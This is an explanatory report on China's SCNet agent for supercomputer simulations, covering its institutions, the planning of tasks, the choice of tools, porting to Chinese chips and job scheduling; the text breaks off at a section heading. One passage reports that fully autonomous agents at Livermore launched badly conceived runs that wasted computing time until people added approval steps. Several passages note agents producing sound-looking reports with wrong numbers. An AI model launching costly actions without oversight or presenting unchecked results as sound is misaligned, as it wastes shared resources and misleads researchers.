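# China's AI agent for running research on supercomputers

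## What China launched in December 2025

On 23 December 2025, in Tianjin, China's national supercomputing network, SCNet, launched an AI agent for scientific computing. A researcher types a request in ordinary language, and the agent carries out the necessary computing and writes up the result. SCNet is a platform through which more than 30 computing centres share their machines and sell time on them, so the agent was added to a service that already had hardware, software and customers.

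The basic English account is *China launches scientific-computing agent for supercomputing network* (2025), published by the state news agency Xinhua the day after the launch. According to Xinhua, the agent splits a research task into parts, schedules computing resources, calls simulation packages, analyses the results and generates a report. Xinhua also reported that work which once took a whole day now takes roughly an hour. The agent supports nearly 100 "high-frequency" scenarios, apparently meaning kinds of calculation that researchers often need. It can also draw on more than 120 knowledge bases (searchable collections of documents or data about a field) in seven areas. Xinhua named four of these areas: AI, "scientific intelligence", industrial simulation and materials science.

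The counts of scenarios and knowledge bases measure the size of the catalogue. Xinhua did not define "scenario", so a hundred scenarios could be a hundred unrelated problems or a hundred variants of one materials calculation.

A national network with many member organisations launched the agent in December 2025, and a commercial company runs the network's platform. Newspapers outside mainland China reported the launch in January 2026. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system*, a Malaysian reprint of a South China Morning Post story, gives the December date and compares the launch with the US government's Genesis Mission.

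### What a researcher had to do by hand

A supercomputer is a large set of computers in one place, connected by a network fast enough for them to work together on a single problem. Many supercomputers pair ordinary processors with accelerator cards, such as GPUs, that do many calculations in parallel. Users log in remotely, often hundreds at a time, and submit jobs. A job is one computation together with a request for processors, memory and time, such as 128 processor cores for six hours. A scheduler, such as the widely used Slurm, queues the jobs and decides when and where each one runs. A user who asks for too much may wait a long time, but if they ask for too few hours, the scheduler will usually stop the job before it finishes.

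A job normally runs a simulation package, a program that computes how a physical system behaves. Airflow packages divide the air around an object into small cells, often millions, and solve the equations of fluid motion across them. Materials packages often use density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing the energies of molecules and materials from quantum mechanics.

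Jiang Dandong, a vice-president of the supercomputer maker Sugon, used a car to explain the SCNet service at a trade fair in September 2026. As Zhao (2026), in *“大国重器”从专业工具走向“人人可用”*, reported for the newspaper China Science Daily, Jiang said that a user need only ask the system to work out the car's drag coefficient. The drag coefficient is a number for how much the shape of the car resists the air:

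C = 2F / (ρv²A)

Here F is the drag force, ρ the density of the air, v the speed and A the area of the car seen from the front. At 30 metres per second, with an air density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and a frontal area of 2.2 square metres, a force of 297 newtons gives a coefficient of 0.25. The simulation is used to find F, which is the hard part of the calculation.

An engineer who does this by hand starts by cleaning up the digital model of the car, since stray gaps and overlapping surfaces can ruin the calculation. The engineer then divides the air into cells, with smaller cells near the bodywork, chooses a turbulence model, sets the wind speed, and writes all of this into the package's input files. The next step is to upload the files to the supercomputer, write a short script that requests processors and time from the scheduler, submit it, and wait. First attempts often fail because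 the solution diverges or the memory runs out, so the engineer has to read the log, change a setting, and queue the job again. After a successful run, the engineer extracts the force, checks that it has settled to a steady value, repeats the run with finer cells to see whether the result changes, and writes a report.

Materials research follows a similar pattern. *多智能体在物理材料计算领域的应用* (Wu, Lu and Gao, 2026), a review of agents in this field, describes a workflow of building a model of the atomic structure, setting the parameters, and then analysing the results.

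People who sell or develop simulation tools say that preparation wears researchers down. DeepModeling's *DeepFlame 2.0*, an announcement from the developers of an open-source combustion simulation package, says that debugging code and configuring cases still dominate many researchers' days. Zhao Ganghui, a director at a research-services company that later put its own agent on SCNet, said that laboratory scientists want to compute the mechanism behind an experiment but are put off by parameter settings and software installation (Zhao, 2026, *CalcGo计算智能体上线国家超算互联网*, a report on the company's product). The existence of these chores is not in dispute, but both complaints come from people promoting a remedy, so they are poor evidence of how many hours the chores take.

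An AI agent, in this setting, is a language model with access to tools. It plans the steps, runs a program, reads the output and decides what to do next, repeating this until it has a result to report. Computing centres had long automated routine work, mostly with workflows, which are sequences of computing steps in which each step uses the output of earlier ones. A fixed workflow follows the steps its author wrote and tends to stop when something unexpected happens. An agent can read the error message, infer that the calculation used too large a time step, and resubmit the job with a smaller one. It can also infer the wrong cause, carry on, and produce a report that looks sound but contains a wrong number.

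Agents on SCNet can reach their tools through "skills" and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A skill is a packaged set of instructions, often with code, for doing one kind of task. MCP is a common standard that lets an agent find and call outside tools.

### Who built SCNet and who runs it

China had been linking its supercomputers for about two decades before SCNet. The Supercomputing Internet Consortium's *超算互联网白皮书* (2024), a white paper that SCNet's member organisations issued in the month the platform opened, gives the history. The China National Grid opened in December 2005 with eight sites. By 2022 it had 22 sites and more than 7,000 research-team users, and most of its work was academic. In July 2017 the national supercomputing centre in Jinan proposed a "supercomputing internet" to connect the six national centres that then existed. The Ministry of Science and Technology adopted the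 plan and started deploying SCNet in Tianjin on 17 April 2023. The ministry wanted the overall layout in place by the end of 2025, and the agent came out eight days before the year ended.

Twenty-two organisations founded the consortium that steers the network, and the national research centre for high-performance computer engineering chairs it. Qian Depei, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, heads the expert panel and wrote the white paper's preface. The platform officially opened in April 2024 in Tianjin's Binhai Hi-Tech Zone, according to The Star.

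The white paper, from April 2024, also explains why a supercomputing network would want something like an agent. According to the paper, China had strong machines but weak software, and it depended heavily on foreign packages that foreign governments might cut off. Qian's preface argued that under such restrictions the country should judge itself by what people achieve with its computers rather than by their speed. For the centres, this meant selling applications that solve a customer's problem instead of selling hours on a machine. The consortium aimed for millions of users, far beyond the academics served by the older grid, and most of them would never learn to write a job script. It also wanted platforms on which users could quickly build applications from workflows and specialist knowledge. The agent launched in December 2025 fits that description fairly well.

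The paper described the planned platform as similar to an online shop, and SCNet's home page looks like one. It offers computing time, software subscriptions, ready-made AI models, datasets and code. Vendors have their own storefronts, including the flagship store of Shuguang Zhisuan (曙光智算), Sugon's computing-services company.

Sugon's role in the network goes well beyond a storefront. In 2020, three years before the ministry's start date, it opened its own service that pooled the resources of more than ten computing centres and scheduled work across them, according to the consortium. Sugon also announced the large machine at SCNet's core site in Zhengzhou, as reported in China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026).

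The platform's legal operator changed four weeks after the agent's launch. The revision history in Shuguang Zhisuan's *超算互联网平台用户协议* (2026), the contract that every SCNet user accepts, shows that Advanced Computing (Tianjin) Information Technology ran the platform until 20 January 2026, when Shuguang Zhisuan took over. The agreement does not identify the earlier company's owners, so it does not show whether Sugon already controlled the operator in December 2025.

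The public body and the private company also share personnel. Cao Zhennan spoke at the launch as deputy director of the research centre, which chairs the consortium. By July 2026 Cao was also appearing as a Sugon vice-president, at an SCNet forum on scientific agents in Zhengzhou. *智惠万象 算网筑基 超级科学计算智能体生态发展论坛在郑州举行* (Li, 2026) reported that the consortium hosted the forum and Shuguang Zhisuan organised it. SCNet is therefore both a state project by origin and a Sugon business in daily operation. Qian and Cao, the two people the press quoted praising the agent, both held posts in the project.

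### Where the news reports came from

The launch has less independent support than the number of reports suggests. Xinhua credited its description of the agent's functions to an article that China Science Daily ran on Wednesday, 24 December. That newspaper comes out under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, of which Qian is a member. CGTN's *China launches scientific-computing agent for supercomputing network* (2025), from the state broadcaster's international service, repeats the Xinhua text nearly word for word, and a website of the Academy reposted it on 26 December. These reports therefore amount to a single source for the one-hour figure.

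The South China Morning Post's story also attributes its description of the agent to China Science Daily, including the remark that the agent doesn't need constant human oversight. But it attributes the one-hour figure to SCNet, and it quotes Cao, whom Xinhua's article never mentions, from the launch event. Its reporters may have had a fuller version of the China Science Daily article, or a second source. In either case, the information came from the people who launched the agent, and nothing in the story indicates that a reporter watched it work or spoke to a scientist who had used it.

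Some of the scale in the January story also reflects the size of the platform. According to The Star's text, China was deploying the system "at scale" for more than a thousand potential institutional users. These are the government agencies, companies, universities and research institutes whose staff use SCNet's computing centres. The story doesn't include a figure for how many of them had tried the agent.

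### What the public accounts leave out

None of these reports names the language model that does the agent's planning, so outsiders cannot look up how it performs on known tests or notice when SCNet replaces it. None describes the tasks behind the comparison between a day and an hour, so nobody can repeat the timing. Users also have no published figure for how often the agent's finished reports are wrong.

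China Science Daily's coverage over the following year did not fill the gaps, though it gave many other figures. In August 2026 Lü Zhuoheng, chief technology officer of Shuguang Zhisuan, told the paper that the platform had gathered more than 17,000 skills, 13,000 MCP tools, 1,000 knowledge bases and 500 agents (Zhao, 2026, *单月近300人加入，共建“生成即验证”AI4S算力底座*). The number of knowledge bases had grown about eightfold since the launch, while the number of scenarios had risen only from "nearly 100" to "more than 100". Lü also said that SCNet checks new agents as users build them, but he did not give the share that fail.

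A month later Jiang, the Sugon vice-president, spoke of more than 400 agents, fewer than Lü had counted. The platform may have removed some, or the two executives may have counted differently. Jiang promised that the drag calculation would produce a highly credible report, but Zhao's article includes no test of that claim. The newspaper's report of 1 December 2026 on CalcGo, the research-services company's agent, is more concrete, with the steps of a catalyst calculation and a numerical result. However, Zhao gives no error rate for that agent either, and the report does not mention the model behind the original agent.

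Builders of comparable systems have disclosed more about their designs, enough for Wu and colleagues to analyse how two systems for computational physics and materials research, VASPilot and PhysAgent, divide a job among several agents and connect them to simulation tools. The three physicists also tried existing systems and found that they fell short in allocating computing resources and in keeping their results consistent with physics.

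## Turning a request into a simulation that is ready to run

In Jiang Dandong's car example, the request to calculate the drag coefficient contains no values. A simulation package can't start from that, because it needs input files in which every setting has a value. An engineer would fill the gaps from training and habit, and by asking the customer. An agent has only the request, any files the user attaches, and the instructions and tools its builders supplied.

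### What the drag request leaves out

The simulation supplies only the force F in the drag formula, C_d = 2F / (ρv²A). The agent has to get the air density ρ, the speed v and the frontal area A from the user, measure them from the digital model of the car, or assume them.

An agent can fairly safely assume a motorway speed and state it in the report, because an ordinary car's drag coefficient changes little across that range. The force grows roughly with the square of the speed, and the formula divides by that square. The car in the earlier calculation had a coefficient of 0.25, from a force of 297 newtons at 30 metres per second. At 40 metres per second the force would be about 528 newtons, which gives the same coefficient.

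The geometry is harder. The simulation needs a digital model of the car, and even a good model leaves several choices open. The wheels may turn or stand still, the road may move under the car or stay fixed, and air may flow through the grille into the engine bay or be blocked by a flat panel. The ride height and wind direction also affect the drag. A designer comparing two bumpers may not care much which options the agent picks, as long as it picks the same ones for both.

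The agent must also choose a mesh, which divides the air into cells, and a turbulence model. A car needs a turbulence model because of its high Reynolds number, a measure of the flow's momentum relative to its viscosity. The number is ρvL/μ, where ρ is the air's density, v the car's speed, L its length and μ the air's viscosity. For a 4.5-metre car at 30 metres per second, it is about nine million. Such a flow contains far too many small eddies to compute one by one in routine work, so engineers approximate some or all of them. Some models compute only the average flow. Large-eddy simulation follows the bigger eddies through time, which takes much more computing. The two approaches can give different drag figures for the same car, especially if the air separates from the bodywork at the rear.

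When a request leaves out a detail, an agent can ask the user or assume an answer. Ten technical questions would leave the user doing much of the setup, so a reasonable rule is to ask only if a wrong guess would change the result and the user is likely to know better. In Zhao's account of Jiang's talk, the SCNet system splits the user's one-sentence request into tasks without asking any questions. Alibaba Cloud sells a comparable service, WorkAgent, that requires more detail from the researcher. According to Leo Zhang's November 2026 column for the technology site TMTPost, which relies mainly on an Alibaba Cloud manager, users state what to compute, how accurate the answer must be, how soon they need it and how much they will spend. The agent turns this into computing tasks and acceptance criteria. In the car example, the required accuracy would largely determine the choice of mesh and turbulence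 model.

### Splitting the job into dependent tasks

Pan, Chard and colleagues (2025), in *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing*, give a compact description of how an agent gets from a request to a result. They work at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, and they divide the process into planning, resolving and executing. In planning, the language model turns the request into goals that don't yet name any software or machine. In resolving, it matches each goal with a tool, a server that offers the tool, and a computing site that has the necessary software and hardware. In executing, the agent obtains authorisation with the user's credentials and runs the tools in turn. In symbols:

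W(p) = Execute(Resolve(Plan(p, L), M, S), Φ)

Here p is the request, L the language model, M the set of MCP servers, S the set of computing sites and Φ the user's credentials.

For the car, a plan might look like this:

| Task | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the car model | The user's file | A closed surface |
| Measure the frontal area | The closed surface | A |
| Divide the air into cells | The closed surface and the speed | A mesh |
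| Write the input files | The mesh, speed, air density and turbulence model | A case that is ready to run |
| Run the simulation | The case | F |
| Calculate the coefficient | F, A, speed and air density | C_d |
| Repeat with finer cells | The closed surface and the first result | An estimate of the mesh error |

The agent can measure the area and build the mesh at the same time, because neither task depends on the other. The mesh depends on the car's speed, because the layer of slowed air next to the bodywork gets thinner as the car goes faster, and the cells there have to be thin enough to capture it. If the user later changes the speed, the agent may have to rebuild the mesh, and a plan that records its dependencies makes that clear.

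*SCP* (Jiang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) presents the Science Context Protocol, an open-source standard from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that turns this kind of plan into a formal document. The paper describes no connection between the protocol and SCNet. A central hub translates the request into several candidate plans and checks them against the available tools, the state of the data, the user's permissions and the budget. It then shows the user the best few, with rough estimates of time, cost and risk. Once the user chooses a plan, the hub writes it as a graph in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Each step lists its tool, inputs, expected outputs and the earlier steps it depends on. The hub keeps every version, so a colleague can replay the work or check the agent's planned steps.

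Jiang and colleagues built SCP on MCP and added a lasting record for each experiment, a central registry with access control, multi-step planning, and connections to laboratory instruments. Their platform offers more than 1,600 tools.

### Choosing a package and writing its input files

Several packages can compute the drag on a car, including the free program OpenFOAM. The choice depends on both the physics and the computing centre. At 30 metres per second, the air moves at about nine per cent of the speed of sound and its density hardly changes, so a solver that treats air as incompressible will do. The same solver would be wrong for an airliner at cruising speed. The computing centre also needs a working copy of the package, a licence that covers the user, and often a version built for its accelerator cards.

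A large catalogue makes this choice harder. At 200 words each, descriptions of SCNet's 13,000 MCP tools would total 2.6 million words, far too many to send to a language model at every step. Pan and colleagues faced a similar problem with a big public collection of bioinformatics tools and built a search server called Rhea. The agent describes what it needs, and Rhea compares that description with the tools' documentation and loads the closest matches.

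To test the search, the team had a language model write 380 queries from training tutorials, each with one correct tool, and measured how often that tool appeared among the top results. Searches over tool names alone did worst. Results improved as the team added short descriptions, longer documentation and the introductory files from the tools' code repositories. On a platform such as SCNet, an agent's choice of tool may depend heavily on how carefully contributors describe their tools. The test covers only the search, and an agent can still pick the wrong tool from a list that includes the right one.

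The next obstacle is writing the input files. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) describes the Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA), a system from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that shows two ways to write them. In MADA, one agent makes the geometry and mesh, another prepares and submits simulations, and a third chooses which designs to try and ranks the results.

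The geometry agent writes commands for two meshing programs, one of which has about 1,500 documented functions. It searches the manuals and example scripts for the passages closest to the request, and the language model uses them to write the commands. Language models are poor at judging a shape from pictures, so for one of the programs MADA describes the shape in text, listing the position, size and neighbours of every corner, edge and surface.

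The language model writes much less for the simulation itself. It passes a few design parameters to a tool, and ordinary code writes the input files. Checks on the server catch incorrect values and return a clear error, so the agent can correct them and try again. A similar tool for cars could accept speeds from 5 to 70 metres per second and reject 300. Menon and colleagues found that agents made fewer errors with narrow tools like these than with broad interfaces that exposed everything.

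### Fixed workflows and free plans

The main design choice is how much of the work the agent plans itself. In one approach, experts write and test a workflow for each common calculation, and the agent picks the right one and fills in the details. In the other, the agent writes a new plan for each request.

Developers can test a fixed workflow against known answers before anyone relies on it. Two users who ask the same question get the same method, so they can compare results, and the computing centre can estimate the cost in advance. Fixed workflows are less reliable for requests that almost fit them. If an agent's only car workflow assumes a closed body, the agent might use it for a convertible with its roof down and produce a report that looks sound despite the wrong assumption.

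The argument for free planning is that research often turns up unexpected results. Menon and colleagues tested MADA on three problems from fusion research, and only one gives this argument much support. In the simplest test, the agents tried to stop a shock wave from turning small ripples between two materials into jets. They ran 20 designs across the permitted range and 20 more around the best one in about 40 minutes. The score, for which lower is better, fell from 4.1 to 3.7. The result is useful, but a fixed workflow could also sample widely, narrow the range and sample again.

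In another test, the team replaced the simulation with a neural network trained on 1,024 full runs, which cut the time per design from half an hour to about 10 milliseconds. They compared five runs of the agent with 100 runs of a standard optimisation method. When the goal was to make the jets as small as possible, all five agent runs found the best answer in fewer than 40 trials, while many of the standard runs got stuck. However, the best answer was a surface with no ripples, which anyone who knew the physics would try early. When the goal was to make the jets as large as possible, the agent settled on a score of 277 and missed the true maximum. It had suggested in its notes that 277 might already be close to the maximum.

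The strongest case for free planning comes from a campaign of 1,800 simulations aimed at keeping a heavy fluid from mixing with the lighter fluid it was pushing into. An initial 200 runs produced two good designs with different starting ripple patterns. After seeing these results, MADA's agents proposed refining each design and also trying each with the other's ripple pattern. One of these swaps gave the best mixing score of the campaign, 0.0179, with only 60 runs. The two refinements used 1,000 and 420 runs and reached 0.0202 and 0.0204. This is only one campaign, and no other method was tried on the same problem for comparison.

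Free planning also wasted computing time in early trials at Livermore, where fully autonomous agents launched badly conceived runs, so the team added a person's approval before major steps. At Argonne, the agent wrote its own Python code to calculate an electronic property of six battery solvents, and the results agreed with published values. But Pan and colleagues saw it give inconsistent outputs for similar requests. As a compromise, MADA lets its agents plan freely but has them act through narrow, tested tools.

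SCNet has not published its agent's planning method. It counts the scenarios the agent supports, which suggests fixed workflows, since a system that could compose any plan would have no obvious number to count. Zhao's description of CalcGo, the catalyst agent that joined the platform later, as a standard pipeline that users call in plain language also suggests this. However, SCNet's procedure for building new agents includes making tools on the spot, which requires at least some free composition, so the platform may well use both approaches.

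### Where the expertise comes from

A general language model has learned a good deal about aerodynamics, but its training may not have covered how a particular company prepares a car for simulation. Skills, MCP tools and knowledge bases can each supply part of what is missing. A skill might instruct the agent to close the gaps around the doors, use thin cells near the bodywork and set the road moving at the speed of the car. An MCP tool would run the meshing program. A knowledge base could hold the software package's manual or earlier results for similar cars.

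Menon and colleagues used only this kind of help and did no extra training of their language models. They found that writing the problem's limits, such as valid parameter ranges, into the instructions worked better than relying on the model's general knowledge.

Shi, Li and colleagues at the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, take nearly the opposite view. In *A collaborative agent with two lightweight synergistic models* (2026), they argue that instructions alone cannot convey the unwritten knowledge that complex tools require. Their system for studying crystals, MatBrain, combines two fairly small models that they trained for the purpose. Mat-R1, which reasons about materials and evaluates results, has 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Mat-T1, which calls the tools, has 14 billion. If the results look unreasonable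 or incomplete, Mat-R1 prompts Mat-T1 to do more work, as co-author Shi Tongyu explained in Xinhua's *Chinese researchers unveil lightweight dual-model AI agent for materials research* (2026).

Part of the argument for two models rests on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about its next word:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to each possible word. Before training, the larger model averaged 0.673 when it answered questions directly, and the smaller one averaged 0.878 when it used tools. Shi and colleagues conclude that reasoning benefits from settled answers and tool use from exploration. But because the models also differ in size, the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of tool use.

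The performance tests are better evidence. Standard prompting for tool use improved the results of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model, by 10 to 20 per cent on simple tasks, but it failed on tasks that needed precise settings, such as working out a crystal's magnetic ordering. Having Mat-T1 make the tool calls instead raised the scores considerably. The full system had the highest accuracy on all seven tasks, ahead of tool-using versions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and Xinhua reported an overall accuracy gain of 66 per cent.

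The test questions came from the same curated collection as MatBrain's training data, which favours MatBrain, and the rival models date from 2025. The cost advantage is easier to accept. The team estimates that MatBrain runs on a workstation costing about $15,000, compared with about $600,000 for the hardware a very large model needs. In its biggest demonstration, MatBrain generated 30,000 candidate catalysts for nitrogen fixation and narrowed them to 38 within 48 hours. The researchers chose one, a compound of cobalt, vanadium and sulphur, for laboratory tests.

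Both groups may be right about their own tools. Livermore's tools hide most of the settings, so the language model has few chances to make mistakes. MatBrain's crystal tools seem to leave more choices to the model. SCNet's catalogue probably suits the Livermore approach better, because outsiders keep adding skills to it. An agent can use a new skill as soon as someone uploads it, whereas a specially trained model might need more training first.

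### SCNet's catalogue and its outside developers

SCNet's catalogue grew quickly in 2026, but its officials' figures are hard to reconcile. China Daily (2025) reported the launch figures. Zhao's August and September reports quote Lü Zhuoheng and Jiang Dandong. *国家超算互联网：累计上线智能体500余个* (2026), a brief on the financial news site 金融界, gives another count from Shuguang Zhisuan's president, He Mujun.

| Date and source | Scenarios | Agents | Skills | MCP tools | Knowledge bases |
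|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, launch | Nearly 100 | No figure | No figure | No figure | Over 120 |
| August 2026, Lü | Over 100 | Over 500 | Over 17,000 | Over 13,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Mid-September 2026, He | Over 170 | Over 500 | Over 10,000 | No figure | No figure |
| Late September 2026, Jiang | No figure | Over 400 | Over 10,000 | Over 13,000 | No figure |

Some of the differences may come from loose rounding, since 170 scenarios is also "over 100" and 17,000 skills is also "over 10,000". But He Mujun also gave a figure of 16,000 "content components", which is fewer than Lü's skills alone. In October, Zhao reported about 1,000 datasets and knowledge bases combined, although Lü had counted more than 1,000 knowledge bases alone. The figures support little more than a claim of rapid growth, and they don't show how many of the items work well or have regular users.

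Much of the future growth is supposed to come from outsiders. Li reported that SCNet announced a recruitment programme for agent developers at the Zhengzhou forum on 9 July 2026, while Yicai Global (2026) dated the launch to 17 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The six-month programme invites universities, research institutes, companies and individual developers to contribute agents, research models and MCP tools. A notice on the finance site Eastmoney also lists skills. Participants can receive computing time, cash, credits for using AI models and help with marketing, according to a DoNews brief labelled as AI-written. Lü told Zhao that nearly 300 developers had joined by 21 August.

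Developers build an agent on the platform in five steps:

1. They describe what the agent should do.
2. The platform generates a design.
3. It searches the catalogue for suitable components.
4. It builds any missing tools.
5. It checks that the result works.

This last check is part of SCNet's policy of verifying while generating, but Lü did not explain what the new agent's output is compared with. Completing one sample calculation is a much easier test than matching measured drag figures for twenty cars.

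### Which language models do the planning

SCNet hasn't named the language model behind its agent, although the model determines how the agent interprets an ambiguous request. The platform had adapted more than 1,900 open models by October 2026, according to Zhao. Internet Info Agency's *National Supercomputing Internet Launches DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 and DeepSeekHarness Agent Framework* (2026) reported that SCNet began offering DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 on 14 August, together with DeepSeek's software for building agents. Customers can download both, but this doesn't show that SCNet's own agent uses either. The agent must have launched with a different model, since this version appeared about eight months later.

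The other builders name their models. Livermore used OpenAI's o3 for its two smaller studies and GPT-5.4 for the 1,800-run campaign. The Argonne and Chicago group used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. MatBrain's two models are trained versions of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family, so SCNet could plausibly build a capable agent without a foreign model.

### Setups that run but are wrong

Agents handle mistakes that produce an error message fairly well. The Argonne agent submitted file transfers with the wrong paths, read the errors and tried again with the right ones. But it also repeated mistakes within a session and sometimes left tasks unfinished. Newer models probably do better than Claude Sonnet 4, but Pan and colleagues gave no failure rate to compare them with.

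Mistakes about the physics often produce no error message. For example, the agent might assume, without telling the designer, that the road under a car is stationary, and the designer might then compare the result with a wind-tunnel test that used a moving belt. Neither figure would look odd by itself, but they may differ by enough to reverse the ranking of two similar cars.

An unsuitable package or method can also run without errors. Standard versions of DFT give silicon a band gap (the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current) of about 0.6 electronvolts, while the measured value is about 1.1. An agent that chose standard DFT because it was in the catalogue would report the lower value without any sign that it was wrong.

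In other cases the method is sound but the inputs describe the wrong problem. Engineers often simulate only half of a symmetrical car to save time. For the car with a drag force of 297 newtons, the half-model gives 148.5. If the agent then uses the whole car's frontal area to calculate the drag coefficient, it gets 0.125, half the true value. An experienced engineer would reject this figure at once because it is far below that of any mass-produced car, but the newcomers the service is meant to attract might accept it.

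Neither the Argonne definition of success nor MatBrain's training directly guards against this. Pan and colleagues count a job as successful if the plan is coherent, every task is matched to a suitable tool and every step runs without error. The half-car calculation meets all these conditions. Shi and colleagues trained Mat-T1 on 20,000 questions without answers and rewarded it for valid, well-formatted and efficient tool calls. They treat a tool call that runs as a sign that it is consistent with the physics, which is only partly true.

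Written descriptions are another source of error, even when experts write them. Menon and colleagues describe the metal in their first test as steel in one passage and copper in another. A simulation would run with either metal, so an agent reproducing the study would need to ask which was right. In the Argonne paper's copper example, the text gives an energy of −130.71 electronvolts and a batch of 49 structures, but a screenshot of the agent's summary shows −131.229 electronvolts and 50 structures. The figures may come from separate runs, but the paper does not explain the difference.

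Catching such errors before the job enters the queue avoids wasting computing time. SCP lets the user choose between plans, and Livermore's system waits for approval before each follow-up study. A short list of assumptions at that point, covering the speed, road, wheels, turbulence model and reference area, would let a car engineer notice if the simulation modeled half a car but used the frontal area of a whole one.

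## Running the simulation on a shared supercomputer

Once the car case is ready, the agent has to pick a computing centre, request processors, memory and time from the centre's scheduler, and wait. If the run fails, it has to find out why and queue again.

### Choosing a site

An agent can start by ruling out centres that can't run the job, for example because the user has no account there, the centre has no working copy of the package, or its machines have too little memory. This often leaves at most one option. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) describes an agent that runs researchers' jobs on two American clusters and a workstation. Of 12 requests checked against the fixed limits of those systems, seven could run on only one system, one could run on none, and four could run on more than one. For those four, the agent looks up which machines are free and recommends one, and the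 researcher confirms it.

SCNet has many more machines, and it hasn't published how its agent chooses among them. In October 2026 Zhao reported that the network linked more than 30 centres in 14 provinces, with over 3.5 million CPU cores and 250,000 accelerator cards. It had nearly 1.8 million registered users, close to the "millions" its founders had aimed for, and had completed 288 million jobs, or about 160 per registered user. SCNet didn't say how many users were active or how many jobs an agent had submitted.

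The core node in Zhengzhou holds a large share of the cards. It had 60,000 in April 2026, according to China Daily. On 10 July, Sugon announced that a 100,000-card machine, the Sugon 8000, was complete and connected to SCNet (Chen, 2026, *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了*, Science and Technology Daily). The machine uses chips from Hygon and other Chinese makers. It handles number formats from FP64, which keeps about 16 significant digits, down to INT8, which stores small whole numbers. Most simulations need precision close to FP64, while a trained AI model can often run on INT8.

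The SCNet agent launched more than six months before the Sugon 8000 was finished, so the claim that a day's work takes an hour can't be based on that machine.

### Software that runs on Chinese chips

The agent can't use an available machine if the simulation package won't run on it. Much scientific software uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and CUDA code runs only on Nvidia's GPUs. To run it on a Chinese card, developers have to port it by rewriting the parts that depend on Nvidia's hardware. Cui (2026) reported in the Guangming Daily article *破解软件迁移难题* that even a mid-sized simulation package can have hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Porting by hand takes weeks or months, according to Lu (2026) in *破解软件迁移难题 “异算方舟”国产计算软件生态平台发布*.

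Until someone does that work, an agent at Zhengzhou can't run the package on the accelerator cards. It can use a different package or look for a version that runs on ordinary processors, though that version may be much slower.

Reports differ on how many packages have been ported. In July, Chen reported that Sugon had optimised more than 300 applications for the core node and that over 70 of them could run on 10,000 cards. In October, He Mujun, the president of Shuguang Zhisuan, spoke of nearly 1,000 adapted applications. In November, *中国异构计算何以“顶天立地”？* (2026), an article on the technology site Zhidongxi, still gave a figure of just over 300 deeply optimised applications. "Adapted" may be a lower standard than "optimised". He Mujun also said that the adaptations could speed up users' calculations by three to six orders of magnitude at best, but he didn't give the baseline needed to interpret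 those gains.

He told Zhao that research teams moving to the Chinese platform do not need to rewrite their code. That is probably true for people who use a package that someone else has already ported, but a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University had to rewrite its code to simulate the exhaust from a cluster of rocket nozzles. Tao (2026) reported in *国产算力为火箭回收“拍了一部三维电影”*, for the technology site IT168, that the team had a basic program running on Nvidia cards. The Chinese cards were fast at arithmetic but relatively slow at fetching data from memory. The usual Runge-Kutta method advances the flow through several stages in each time step and accesses memory at every stage, so with N stages its efficiency is at best 1/N of that of a single-stage method. An agent that only translated the old code line by line would have kept this slow method. The team instead used a gas-kinetic scheme, which does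 more arithmetic per memory access, and eventually ran a mesh of 6.77 trillion cells.

Language models can do some of the translation. In June 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computer network centre, Sugon and other partners released a set of tools that includes BoundX, a model trained on code for Chinese GPUs. A developer uploads CUDA code, and BoundX converts, compiles and runs it. Zuo Decheng of the Harbin Institute of Technology told Cui that porting code by hand easily introduces hidden errors and that automatic checks of syntax and logic make AI-assisted porting safer. Neither newspaper gave a success rate. Ported code can pass such checks and still produce a slightly different drag figure, so it has to reproduce known results before an agent can rely on it.

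The same release includes Agent-HiReFlow, a fluid-simulation agent that sets parameters, starts the solver and diagnoses faults. Its developers announced these functions but gave no figures for how often they work.

### Asking for processors, memory and time

Many centres measure use in core-hours, the number of processor cores multiplied by the hours the job holds them. If the car simulation needs five hours on 128 cores, it uses 640 core-hours. *Agentic Orchestration of HPC Applications in Cloud* (Sochat and Milroy, 2026) lists a 64-core cloud machine at $1.68 an hour. At that price, the run would cost about $17.

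Now suppose that four times as many cores would make the run only two and a half times as fast, because the cores spend more of their time exchanging data. The cost of a bad request then looks like this:

| Request | What happens | Core-hours used |
|---|---|---|
| 128 cores for 6 hours | The job finishes in 5 hours | 640 |
| 512 cores for 3 hours | The job finishes in 2 hours | 1,024 |
| 128 cores for 4 hours | The scheduler stops the job, and a second run starts from the beginning | 1,152 |
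| The same, with the state saved every 90 minutes | The second run starts from hour 3 | 768 |

The 512-core job runs for three hours less but costs 60 per cent more. It may not finish any sooner, because it can't start until the scheduler finds 512 free cores.

Asking for too much time usually doesn't use extra core-hours, because the charge stops when the job does, but it can lengthen the wait. If 128 cores are free for the next eight hours, until a large job is due to start, the scheduler can fit a six-hour request into the gap. A user who asks for 24 hours as a precaution will have to wait for another slot. Requesting too little memory tends to stop a job early. A 128-core job that fails after ten minutes wastes only about 21 core-hours, but it has to queue again.

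An agent can avoid most of this with a short trial. If 100 steps of the car simulation take six minutes on 128 cores, 5,000 steps will take about five hours, so six hours is a sensible request. The agent also has to know the centre's conventions. Liu and colleagues found that when they requested eight cores on one cluster, they got four physical cores, because the cluster counted each core twice, once for each thread it could run. Their program's eight threads then had to share four cores.

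### What the scheduler doesn't know

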